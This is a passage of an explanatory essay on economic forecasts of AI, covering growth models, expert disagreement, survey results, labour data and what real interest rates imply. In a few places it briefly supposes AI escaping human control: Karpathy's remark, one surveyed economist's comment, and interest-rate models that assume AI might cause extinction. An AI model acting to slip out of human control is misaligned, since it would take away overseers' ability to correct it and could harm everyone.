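Modest growth can also come with large losses for workers. In one variant, AI is as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario, but capital is scarce, and AI mostly replaces people instead of helping them and creates no new tasks for them. Output is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labour income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of output. Most of the gain goes to the owners of capital.

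### Why research adds so little in the model

In this model, AI adds very little to growth by speeding up research. Even in the extreme scenario, it raises the stock of useful ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030.

The model assumes that the country spends the same share of its output on research with or without AI. If AI makes the economy 5 percent larger, the research budget is also 5 percent larger, which raises the growth of ideas by at most 5 percent. That would lift TFP growth from 1 percent a year to no more than 1.05 percent.

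Ideas also become harder to find, and they take time to accumulate. In the extreme scenario, research spending in 2030 is about a third higher than it would be without AI. If it stayed that much higher, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger, but getting there would take decades.

The result therefore depends on how the model represents research. In the model, AI helps scientists only by making the whole economy more productive, and new ideas don't improve AI. Any self-improvement has to be included in the assumptions about how capable AI becomes. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't produce an explosion driven by research, and that its estimate of this effect is probably too low. So the result is not evidence against a software intelligence explosion.

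The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. This omission matters for bottlenecks because physical work becomes scarce in the extreme scenario. Wages outside cognitive occupations end up 34 percent higher than they would be without AI, which would give employers a strong incentive to buy robots.

If AI could do all cognitive work but no physical work, the maximum gain in output might still be fairly large. Cognitive occupations employ about 62 percent of American workers. In the simple economy with σ at 0.5, making their work free would raise output about sevenfold, provided that all these workers could move into the remaining jobs. Erdil uses a narrower category, jobs that people can do from home, which account for 46 percent of wages. With that figure, output would rise about 3.4-fold.

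Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, which helps show what "larger than most people imagine" would mean. They asked what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save, then put each person's answers into the model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent a year in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half.

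The respondents did not forecast growth themselves, and only 3,259 of them answered all the questions required for the model. Still, if the result is roughly right, ordinary Americans already expect AI abilities and uses that would produce faster growth than in the dot-com boom.

### Slow adoption and steady growth

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on slow adoption than on missing abilities. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and firms to change how they work. They expect the whole process to take decades, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work.

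The need for people to supervise AI would not by itself keep the effects small. If people spent a tenth of their present effort on supervision and AI did everything else for free, output in the simple economy could rise to at most 100 times today's level. The argument for modest effects therefore depends on slow adoption, or on supervision taking up a large share of the work.

Some evidence suggests that companies are adopting AI slowly. In a 2025 MIT study, 95 percent of companies' pilot projects with custom-built AI tools failed, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The figure is widely quoted as if it covered all AI pilots, but those based on general models such as ChatGPT succeeded 40 percent of the time. The custom tools often failed because they didn't fit the way employees worked, much as early electric motors didn't fit factories designed for steam.

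At a New York Times conference in December 2024, Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think and matter much less. This is almost the reverse of the claim that the singularity will come later but be larger. However, Altman was talking about the first AGI, and he expected a long period of further progress between AGI and superintelligence, so he could still expect enormous effects later.

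Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, said in October 2025 that AGI was at least a decade away, as Fortune (2025) reported. He told Patel that he had looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in GDP figures and couldn't find them. Each technology spread so gradually that growth stayed at about 2 percent a year, and he expects the same of AI.

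Karpathy's experience with self-driving cars made him sceptical of impressive demonstrations. Around 2014 he had a perfect ride in a car from Waymo, Google's self-driving project, yet more than a decade later he considered the technology far from finished. He describes the work as a "march of nines", in which each step in reliability, from 90 percent to 99 and then to 99.9, takes as much effort as reaching 90 percent did.

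He also guesses that 10 to 20 percent of the economy is knowledge work that people could do from home. In the simple economy, making that much work free would raise output by only 23 to 56 percent. His figure is far below Erdil's 46 percent of wages, so part of their disagreement about the size of AI's effects may come from how they count jobs.

Patel objected that AGI would differ from earlier inventions because it would amount to billions of extra workers. He also cited the Industrial Revolution, and Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which had grown by more than 10 percent a year for decades. Karpathy replied that computers had also taken over human labour without changing the growth rate. He said he was open to persuasion, but he thought Patel was assuming a sudden jump to a machine that could do everything.

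On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Andrej Karpathy said he expects AI to do some things, fail at others and spread gradually. That is a reasonable forecast for AI with important weaknesses, but it doesn't cover AI that could do every job. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that Karpathy is partly denying the premise that AGI will exist.

Karpathy's forecast is modest only when measured by economic growth. He thinks a heavily automated society would feel very foreign, and that people would probably lose understanding and control of it gradually.

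### How quickly will the last tasks fall?

In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate, Besiroglu gave a 65 percent chance of explosive growth after AI became able to do most or all human tasks, and the economist Matt Clancy gave 10 to 20 percent. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's average rate, or about 20 percent a year, for at least ten years. Clancy noted that this would fit about 90 years of ordinary progress into a decade.

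Clancy explained his doubts with a model in which inventing anything requires many tasks and none can be skipped. If machines take over half of the tasks, progress doesn't speed up until the displaced workers move to the other half, and then it doubles. But if machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year while innovation becomes 1 percent harder, the two effects cancel out, and growth stays steady for as long as this continues. Clancy thinks this is roughly what happened in the twentieth century.

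Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth would probably require automation to be either complete or much faster. Most of their disagreement is therefore about speed, and the simple formula with σ at 0.5 shows how much that matters. The table assumes that automated tasks become free and that workers move to the remaining tasks, and it leaves out all other sources of growth.

| Share of the remaining human tasks that AI takes over each year | Economic growth per year | Years until people do only a tenth of tasks |
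|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 229 |
| 5% | 11% | 45 |
| 9% | 21% | 24 |
| 13% | 32% | 17 |

Besiroglu expected the world to have enough computing power to automate 90 percent of tasks within a few decades of having enough for the first 20 percent. In the formula, going from 20 to 90 percent multiplies output by 64. Over twenty years, that would mean growth of 23 percent a year, which just counts as explosive by their definition. Over thirty years, it would mean only 15 percent a year. So even on Besiroglu's assumptions, a moderate delay in automation could keep growth from being explosive.

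Besiroglu's main reply to the bottleneck argument is that bottlenecks attract investment. If AI makes office work cheap, manufacturing and construction become relatively more expensive, and investors can earn more by automating them. AI could also do much of the research needed to automate them. He thinks bottlenecks would prevent explosive growth only if AI could never do a large share of tasks, perhaps a quarter or more.

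Clancy answered that this incentive has always existed. Wages have risen for a century, firms have spent more and more on research, and machines have freed many people to work on automating what was left, but growth hasn't sped up. Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and needed engineers to design them and reorganise the work around them, whereas one AI model can learn many tasks at once and companies can improve it by buying more computing power.

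Besiroglu's answer explains why the past might be a poor guide, but it doesn't establish that AI will automate the remaining tasks quickly. Both men would expect steady growth during steady automation, so we can't tell from the twentieth century what would happen if automation became ten times as fast. Clancy's more useful evidence is that extra research spending and higher wages didn't speed up automation in the past.

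He also listed many obstacles that he expects to slow AI down:

- Robots may not be good enough for physical work, and raw materials may be scarce.
- Some jobs leave few records to learn from, so an AI might have to learn them as slowly as an apprentice.
- Crops need time to grow, diseases need time to progress in a drug trial, and people have only so many hours to watch films.
- Laws require licences, permits and safety tests.
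- Audiences may want human performers, and voters may want human judges and politicians.
- In advertising, politics and patent disputes, rivals could use AI mainly to cancel out each other's efforts.

Besiroglu had answers to some of these. Engineers could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and better simulations could replace some experiments. He argued that a scarce material matters only if it is vital, has no substitute, and can't be produced in much larger amounts. Clancy found many of these answers speculative. He argued that different obstacles would slow different industries, not that any one obstacle would stop explosive growth. Industries without obstacles might advance very quickly, but their products would become so cheap that they would make up little of the economy.

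Besiroglu also argued that persistent bottlenecks could make the eventual change more sudden. While people still do the last tasks, machines keep getting better at everything else, but most of that improvement is wasted until AI learns the last tasks too.

In a made-up example, σ is 0.5 and machines can at first do all but the last tenth of tasks, so everyone works on those. Each row shows machines' productivity, relative to people's at the start, when machines become able to do the last tenth too.

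| Machine output per task | Total output just before | Total output just after | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53 | 100 | 1.9-fold |
| 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 | 11-fold |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10,000 | 101-fold |

The longer the last tasks take to automate, the more output jumps when they are automated. But the delay makes the change more abrupt without making the resulting economy larger, as with a hardware overhang.

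The jump also requires a point at which people no longer slow down any part of the work. Clancy thinks it is just as likely that solving old problems will create new ones, as it usually has. Machines could then keep improving for decades while total output in the example stayed below 100.

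## Do experts disagree about the date or about the size?

Besiroglu and Clancy gave very different odds of explosive growth, although both assumed AI that could do most or all human tasks, so they disagreed about the size of AI's effect rather than its date. Most published forecasts don't separate the two as clearly. An economist who forecasts much faster growth than another may expect better AI sooner, or may expect the same AI to do more for the economy.

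### Forecasts from 0.07 to 30 percent

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), by the economist Tom Cunningham, collects 14 estimates, published between March 2023 and September 2025, of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points, and the other two are 18 and 30. The table shows six of the 14, including those by the bank Goldman Sachs, the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a research group at the University of Pennsylvania) and the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek.

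| Estimate | Extra growth a year (percentage points) | Assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | Firms use it for 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 | It affects about a tenth of current output, and perhaps 15 percent within two decades |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | It could do up to a quarter of current work, but no outdoor or physical jobs |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 | It makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and speeds up innovation |
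| Korinek and Suh | 18 | It can do every task within twenty years |
| Epoch AI's GATE model | 30 | It can eventually do any task |

The highest growth estimates also assume the most capable AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites Cunningham's view that forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and much less over how quickly firms will adopt it or how well it can replace human services.

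In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) says he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks this might happen, and that things would then "go bananas". If other economists haven't asked the question either, their low forecasts are weak evidence of what they would expect from AGI.

The collected estimates are weaker evidence for his view than they appear in the table, because they are not independent. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank used Acemoglu's method. Those at the Bank for International Settlements based their productivity assumption on the Goldman Sachs and Baily studies.

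The two highest figures are not really forecasts either, and both are total growth rates, not the growth AI adds. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent comes from one of three scenarios. The 30 percent comes from GATE, and Erdil, the GATE paper's lead author, has said his own "timelines for that kind of growth are longer".

### Three assumptions behind the gap

Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, starts from a similar list of forecasts but doesn't attribute the whole gap between them to beliefs about AI. He traces it to assumptions about which tasks AI can do, how quickly institutions will let people use it, and whether it can automate innovation.

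Acemoglu distinguishes easy tasks, where success is simple to measure, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers. He argues that without a clear measure of success, AI can only imitate the average person. In his account, workers who lose easy tasks to AI move into hard ones, and productivity across the economy barely rises. Korinek thinks tasks vary gradually in difficulty and that AI will take over harder and harder ones as developers use more computing power and data. He expects AI to take over medical diagnosis eventually and is unsure only about when. In a ten-year forecast, this disagreement about dates looks like one about size, because the forecast leaves out tasks that AI learns in year eleven.

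The assumption about institutions concerns the economy more than AI. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expect regulation, licensing and legal liability to slow adoption. A hospital that wants AI to read medical images needs an approved device and an insurer that will pay for it, and it needs to know who is liable if the device misses a tumour. Goldman Sachs expects investors to fund whatever earns a profit, and firms and regulators to adapt.

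Disagreement about the innovation assumption is partly about AI and partly about economics. Experts can disagree about whether AI can do research by itself, and about whether the extra researchers could make discoveries fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Shenk suggests a test for each assumption. If AI is learning hard tasks, wage gaps between occupations should narrow faster than retraining can explain. If institutions are adapting, adoption should spread to regulated fields such as health care. If AI is automating innovation, research output should grow with spending on computing power rather than with the number of staff.

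He explains the forecasts better than he measures the gap between them. He says Acemoglu's and Korinek's figures differ by a factor of 25, but he is comparing Acemoglu's total of 0.71 percent over ten years with Korinek's 18 percent per year. On an annual basis, they differ by a factor of more than 200.

### A survey with three scenarios

Karger and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking the same people for both unconditional and conditional forecasts. An unconditional forecast is what someone expects overall, and a conditional forecast is what they would expect if a particular scenario came true. If two people give the same conditional forecasts but different unconditional ones, they must disagree about how likely the scenarios are.

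The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people about eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Most of the analysis combines the two AI groups into one group of 52 "AI experts".

The three scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
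- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and can finish years of research in months or days. Robots can clean up in any kitchen in the world and fix the plumbing while they are there.

AI has to do these things about as cheaply and reliably as human professionals. But people don't have to be using it widely, because the scenarios cover only what AI can do.

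On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6 percent chance, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. The table gives median forecasts of annual American growth.

| Assumption | Economists, 2025–29 | Economists, 2045–49 | Superforecasters, 2045–49 | AI experts, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unconditional) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Slow progress | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
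| Moderate progress | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 5.3% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5 percent growth for 2025–29 is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, but barely above the 2.4 percent of the previous five years. Although the economists expect a lot of progress in AI, this small increase is consistent with their other answers. The average of their forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by the chance of each, is also about 2.5 percent.

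Even if these economists became certain of rapid progress, their growth forecast for 2045–49 would rise by only a percentage point, to 3.5 percent. Karger and colleagues calculate that the American economy in 2050 would be 25 percent larger with rapid progress than in the unconditional forecast. That is still far from explosive growth, so expecting advanced AI sooner would not by itself bring the typical economist much closer to Erdil's view.

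The economists' most common reason for expecting low growth was that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity did. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. One economist linked low growth to a large change, writing that people might lose control of AI, with most of civilisation destroyed and growth reduced to zero.

The economists were also much less certain about the effects of rapid progress than the medians suggest. The typical economist saw a 10 percent chance that growth in 2045–49 would be below 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it would be above 7 percent. Forecasts of the labour force varied widely too. The median forecast was that 55 percent of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2050 after rapid progress, compared with about 62 percent now. But when Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts,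 they found about a 14 percent chance that the share would fall below 45 percent.

### Dividing up the variance

Karger and colleagues then calculated how much of the total uncertainty comes from disagreement about AI and how much from disagreement about its effects. They measured uncertainty by variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which can be split into parts that add up to the total.

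Take two forecasters, Ann and Bob. Ann expects growth of 5 percent on average, and Bob expects 3 percent. They could have arrived at these figures by disagreeing about AI or about its effects:

- **About AI:** Both think growth would be 6 percent with rapid progress and 2 percent without it. Ann gives rapid progress a 75 percent chance, and Bob gives it 25 percent.
- **About effects:** Both give rapid progress a 50 percent chance and expect 2 percent growth without it. With it, Ann expects 8 percent and Bob expects 4 percent.

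Recessions and other surprises would leave both of them unsure about growth even if they knew how AI would progress. In the table, this uncertainty adds an assumed variance of 1.

| Source of variance | Ann and Bob disagree about AI | Ann and Bob disagree about effects |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 1 | 1 |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 0 | 2 |
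| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3 | 4 |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 7 |

When Ann and Bob disagree about AI, their overall forecasts of 5 and 3 percent are each one point from the average, which gives a variance of 1. When they disagree about effects, their forecasts for rapid progress, 8 and 4 percent, are each two points from the average. The resulting variance of 4 is halved because rapid progress has a 50 percent chance. The figures of 3 and 4 arise because neither of them knows which scenario will happen.

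The next table gives the actual results for economic growth. Karger and colleagues combined slow and moderate progress into one scenario for this calculation.

| Source of variance | Economists, 2025–29 | Economists, 2045–49 | AI experts, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 65.1% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 31.1% |
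| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

For 2025–29, disagreement about effects contributes about fifty times as much variance as disagreement about AI, the opposite of what we would expect if Cunningham were right. But most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth, and both kinds of disagreement are small by comparison.

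Simpler comparisons give a similar result. Economists who thought rapid progress was more likely expected it to bring growth of 3.3 percent in 2025–29, while the others expected 3.5 percent. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put some of the same questions to a separate panel. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the median in the main survey, but still forecast growth of 2.5 percent for 2025–29.

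However, disagreement about the odds of rapid AI progress contributes so little partly because the economists expect such progress to have so little effect on growth. The contribution is the variance in the odds people give, multiplied by the square of the effect on growth. The published figures for 2025–29 imply an effect of about one percentage point. If everyone agreed that rapid progress would add ten points instead, the same disagreement about the odds would contribute 100 times as much variance, which is almost twice as much as the economists' disagreement about effects contributes now.

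Cunningham may therefore be right about a different group of people. Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil mostly argue about the date because they agree that the effect will be enormous. The economists in the survey mostly expect a modest effect, so the date makes little difference to their forecasts.

### Doubts about the survey

Some of the disagreement about effects may be disagreement about what AI will be able to do. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people who assume rapid progress may imagine different machines. People who departed from the scenarios usually assumed, in their written explanations, that AI would get better at mental work faster than robots improved. Karger and colleagues doubt that this affected the results much.

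But if bottleneck tasks limit growth, the ceiling on output depends heavily on how many tasks are left to people. Someone who expects robots to lag might therefore forecast much less growth than a colleague with the same views on economics. The calculation would count this as a disagreement about effects.

The dates also don't match, because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030 and the first growth forecast covers the five years up to the beginning of 2030. AI that reached the rapid level only in late 2030 would come too late to affect growth in that period, although the weaker AI before it could. The forecast of 3.3 percent is therefore poor evidence of how much economists think such powerful AI would affect growth.

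The forecast for 2045–49 avoids this problem, but the scenarios leave open what happens to AI after 2030. Two people could both accept the rapid scenario, yet one might expect progress to stop in 2031 and the other might expect superintelligence by 2040. Their different growth forecasts would again look like a disagreement about effects. This may help explain why disagreement about effects makes up 31.1 percent of the variance among AI experts for 2045–49, compared with 14.3 percent for 2025–29.

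The combined results can't show explosive growth because Karger and colleagues counted any growth rate above 10 percent as 10 percent, to keep a few extreme forecasts from dominating the variance. This doesn't affect the medians, but they don't show that about a quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10 percent or more in 2045–49 after rapid progress.

People also gave only three growth figures for each range of outcomes: a middle forecast, a low one that they thought growth had a 10 percent chance of falling below, and a high one that they thought it had a 10 percent chance of exceeding. Someone who thought explosive growth had a 9 percent chance of happening could therefore honestly give 5 percent growth as their high forecast.

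Karger and colleagues displayed past growth prominently beside their survey questions, and they suggest that people may have relied on it too much, which may also have lowered the forecasts. The public's median forecast in their survey was 2.4 percent growth for 2025–29. Korinek and his co-authors collected answers about AI's abilities and use that implied 5.3 percent growth in 2030. The two surveys had different samples and covered different periods, but the gap may also arise because people don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply for growth.

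The samples were small and may not be representative. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 121 were in the final sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. When Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of economists who were underrepresented, the median forecast for 2045–49 after rapid progress fell from 4 percent to 3.5 percent.

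### Would later AI have a larger effect?

Karger and colleagues did not ask whether AI that arrives later would have a larger effect. Their scenarios vary what AI can do by a fixed date, so the scenario with the earliest progress also has the most powerful AI. To test this, researchers could describe the same AI arriving in 2030 and in 2045 and ask for a growth forecast for the ten years after each date.

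The survey's closest evidence on this question is its forecast for 2045–49 after slow progress up to 2030. That leaves well over a decade for a late breakthrough, yet the median economist expects growth of only 2 percent. Perhaps economists think the breakthrough would come after 2050, or perhaps they would expect little from it at any date.

Another rough test gives no consistent sign that people who expect AI later also expect it to do more. Economists who gave rapid progress lower odds forecast that it would bring growth of 3.3 percent in 2045–49, while those who gave it higher odds forecast 4 percent. Among AI experts, those who gave it lower odds forecast slightly more growth, 5.4 percent compared with 5 percent. These differences are small compared with the spread of answers within each group.

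## Can today's economic data tell a large change to come from a small one?

Current economic data don't yet show whether the change will be large or small. Growth in 2026 could easily be about 2 percent whether AI is going to transform the economy in 2040 or never do much. Long-term interest rates are more promising because they depend on what investors expect decades ahead, but economists disagree about how to interpret them.

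### The identification problem

Economists have an identification problem when several explanations fit the same data. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth this year in each of two economies. Its yearly contribution then stays constant in the first economy and doubles each year in the second.

| Year | Added growth, first economy | Added growth, second economy | Approximate gap in output so far |
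|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | none |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 5.7% |
| 7 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 12% |

A mild recession could hide the gap for the first four years, but the gap would be obvious by the seventh. The second economy might even look worse at first, because firms' uncounted investments lower measured productivity, a pattern known as the J-curve.

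Korinek and colleagues describe the same problem in the labour market. Measured use of AI has grown rapidly, but its effects on American jobs as a whole have been small. That could mean the country is in their modest scenario, or at the very beginning of a more extreme one. In their model, the scenarios differ little until after 2027. By 2030, AI raises unemployment by only a tenth of a percentage point in the modest scenario, while in the extreme one labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent.

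GDP also largely leaves out what people gain from using AI at home. Someone who gets free help with a tax form or a child's homework may be better off without adding anything to measured output.

Ordinary growth is still evidence against one of the four views in this debate, that AI will cause a large change soon. Suppose someone gives each of the four combinations of date and size a 25 percent chance. They think growth has a 40 percent chance of staying near 2 percent through 2028 if a large change comes soon, and a 95 percent chance under each of the other views. If it does, the chance of a large change soon falls to about 12 percent, and each of the others rises to about 29 percent. "Later but larger" and "later and smaller" remain equally likely, so a few more years of slow growth would be evidence about the date but almost none about the eventual size.

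### Jobs for young workers

The most discussed sign that AI is affecting employment concerns people at the start of their careers. In a March 2026 review of the evidence, Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that compared occupations by how exposed they are to AI. After generative AI came into wide use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to other workers. Older workers saw little effect. Wages in the exposed jobs rose, which would make sense if firms were keeping fewer but more experienced staff.

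A comparison between occupations can't rule out other causes. If software companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, for example, they might have stopped recruiting graduates even without AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) checked this using Danish data on which firms had adopted generative AI. They found a similar decline among young workers, but no clear link to whether a firm used AI.

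This weakens the case that AI caused the decline, but doesn't rule it out. A firm that hasn't adopted AI might stop hiring juniors because it expects to adopt it soon, or because it is losing customers to a rival that already has. The comparison between firms would miss both effects. Denmark may also differ from the United States.

Two broader studies point to small effects so far. Davis (2026) found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the American economy since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable.

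Even if AI caused the whole decline among young workers, that decline would be a poor guide to what comes next. If the affected group made up 2 percent of the workforce, a 13 percent fall would equal only about a quarter of a percent of all jobs. That could be the first stage of a much wider loss, or it could be close to the full effect if AI is good at the tasks firms give to beginners and stays bad at the rest.

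### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish propose looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Lenders become scarce, so borrowers have to offer more. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

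r = ρ + a × g

Here r is the real interest rate over some period, g is the growth rate people expect, and ρ is their impatience, which includes the chance that they will die before the loan is repaid. How much they dislike having more to spend in some years than in others is measured by a. Chow and his co-authors set ρ at 1 percent and a at 1, so the real rate is 1 + 2 = 3 percent if people expect growth of 2 percent, and 31 percent if they expect explosive growth of 30 percent.

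Expecting a catastrophe also raises real interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. Suppose people think humanity has a 50 percent chance of dying out next year, and otherwise expect their income to stay the same. Ignoring ordinary impatience, they will lend 10 dollars only if they are promised 20 back, an interest rate of 100 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that nobody will be alive to collect. So we couldn't tell from high real rates whether investors expected AI to make them rich or kill them.

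Comparing the yields on bonds of different lengths could in principle separate the date of a large change from its size. A ten-year bond's yield depends on average growth over the next ten years, and a thirty-year bond's yield on average growth over the next thirty. The table uses the Ramsey rule, assuming investors are certain about the future and treating growth as continuous.

| What investors are certain of | 5-year rate | 10-year rate | 20-year rate | 30-year rate |
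|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at 2 percent | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Growth rises to 5 percent after 5 years | 3% | 4.5% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Growth rises to 30 percent after 5 years | 3% | 17% | 24% | 26% |
| Growth rises to 30 percent after 20 years | 3% | 3% | 3% | 12% |

The bond maturity at which interest rates start to climb indicates when investors expect the change, and the height of the climb indicates how large they expect it to be. If they expected a later but larger change, short bonds would have ordinary rates and the longest bonds would have very high ones. A change more than thirty years away would not affect any of these bonds.

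This works much less well when investors are unsure. An extra dollar means little to someone who has become enormously rich, so people who buy bonds care mainly about the futures in which they don't become rich. The next table uses the same assumptions, except that investors now see only a 50 percent chance of a change in 20 years.

| What might happen in 20 years, with a 50 percent chance | 30-year rate |
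|---|---|
| Growth rises to 10 percent | 4.1% |
| Growth rises to 30 percent | 5.1% |
| Humanity dies out | 5.3% |

Tripling the growth rate adds only one percentage point to the interest rate, and no amount of growth could push the interest rate above 5.3 percent. An interest rate of 5.1 percent would also be consistent with investors being certain that growth would rise to about 8 percent. The yield on a fifty-year bond could distinguish the two cases, since it would be about 4.4 percent if investors were uncertain and 6.8 percent if they were certain. Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond in 2021, but bonds that long are rare.

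Under uncertainty, the thirty-year rate is better evidence of how likely a very large change is than of how large it would be. That limits its use for testing whether the change will be "larger".

### What rates implied in 2022

Chow and his co-authors calculated how much different forecasts of transformative AI should raise the American thirty-year real interest rate. They assumed that it would either lift growth to 30 percent a year or, with a 15 percent chance, cause human extinction.

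| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 percent by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20 percent by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45 percent by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50 percent by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50 percent by 2027 | 13 |

At the end of 2022 the actual rate was 1.6 percent, already below the 2.8 percent the model gives with no prospect of transformative AI. Chow and his co-authors concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years and giving it fairly low odds over thirty to fifty years.

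Their conclusions about the short dates were better supported than those about the long ones. A rise of 13 percentage points would be impossible to miss, since real rates in their data had never been above 5 percent. But nobody knows exactly what the rate would have been without AI. If an ageing population would otherwise have pushed it down to 0.5 percent, the actual 1.6 percent could have reflected a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043.

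They also considered the possibility that investors were wrong. Anyone who saw the mistake could then profit by betting that rates would rise, and they estimated that at least a trillion dollars was at stake in American government bonds alone. They doubted that traders would leave so much money untouched. However, a trader who is right about 2040 may lose money for years first and have to abandon the bet, and the bet would never pay if AI killed everyone without warning.

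Share prices are harder to interpret. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) explains that faster growth should raise future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them, so the average share price could rise or fall. Share prices also might not reflect the profits of the most successful AI company, which could be privately owned or taken over by a government. Faster growth and a chance of extinction both raise interest rates, but a chance of extinction lowers share prices.

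### Do rates really follow growth?

The same paper tests the theory on inflation-linked government bonds. Their payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields show the real interest rate directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on these bonds tended to come before faster growth. Chow and colleagues also compared real rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years in a broader set of countries. Rates were usually higher when forecasters expected more growth.

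The link was weaker than in the worked example, with their estimates of a averaging about 0.5 rather than 1. At that value, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 30 percent would add about 14 percentage points to the real rate instead of 28. That would still be enormous, but the estimate comes from countries where expected growth changed by a few points at most. Changes in expected growth also explained no more than 10 percent of the variation in changes in real rates, so other things must have moved rates too. The 2023 draft's section on testing cause and effect with news about patents was unfinished.

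Earlier studies found a weak or even negative link between real rates and growth. Chow and his co-authors blame this partly on how those studies estimated expected inflation and partly on their use of short-term rates. When a central bank raises rates to fight inflation, growth tends to slow, so over a year or two high rates and low growth go together. Over decades, the effect of growth on rates should outweigh this short-term effect.

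There are also reasons why explosive growth might not raise rates at all:

- **Fear of losing out:** If AI makes the future less certain, people may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. This could happen even if growth is much faster on average.
- **New goods:** If AI keeps inventing things worth buying, extra money may stay valuable however rich people become, so they would have no less reason to save.
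- **Comparison with others:** If people care only about having more than their neighbours, growth that makes everyone richer together won't change how much they save.

None of these stops the threat of extinction from raising rates, because dead people can't use their savings.

Caleb Maresca models an economy in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe assets falls to almost zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). AI automates most human labour, and its gains go mainly to people who own risky assets such as shares. The extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. If Maresca is right, low interest rates are not evidence that investors expect AI to have a small effect.

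Chow and his co-authors partly anticipated this. They argued that rich investors influence prices more than poor ones do, so if AI made the rich richer, their reluctance to save would push interest rates up. They also thought 30 percent growth would have to benefit nearly everyone. These replies are more convincing for people who are sure they will own the winning companies than for people who might lose their jobs and can't tell which shares to buy.

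### Falling yields after AI releases

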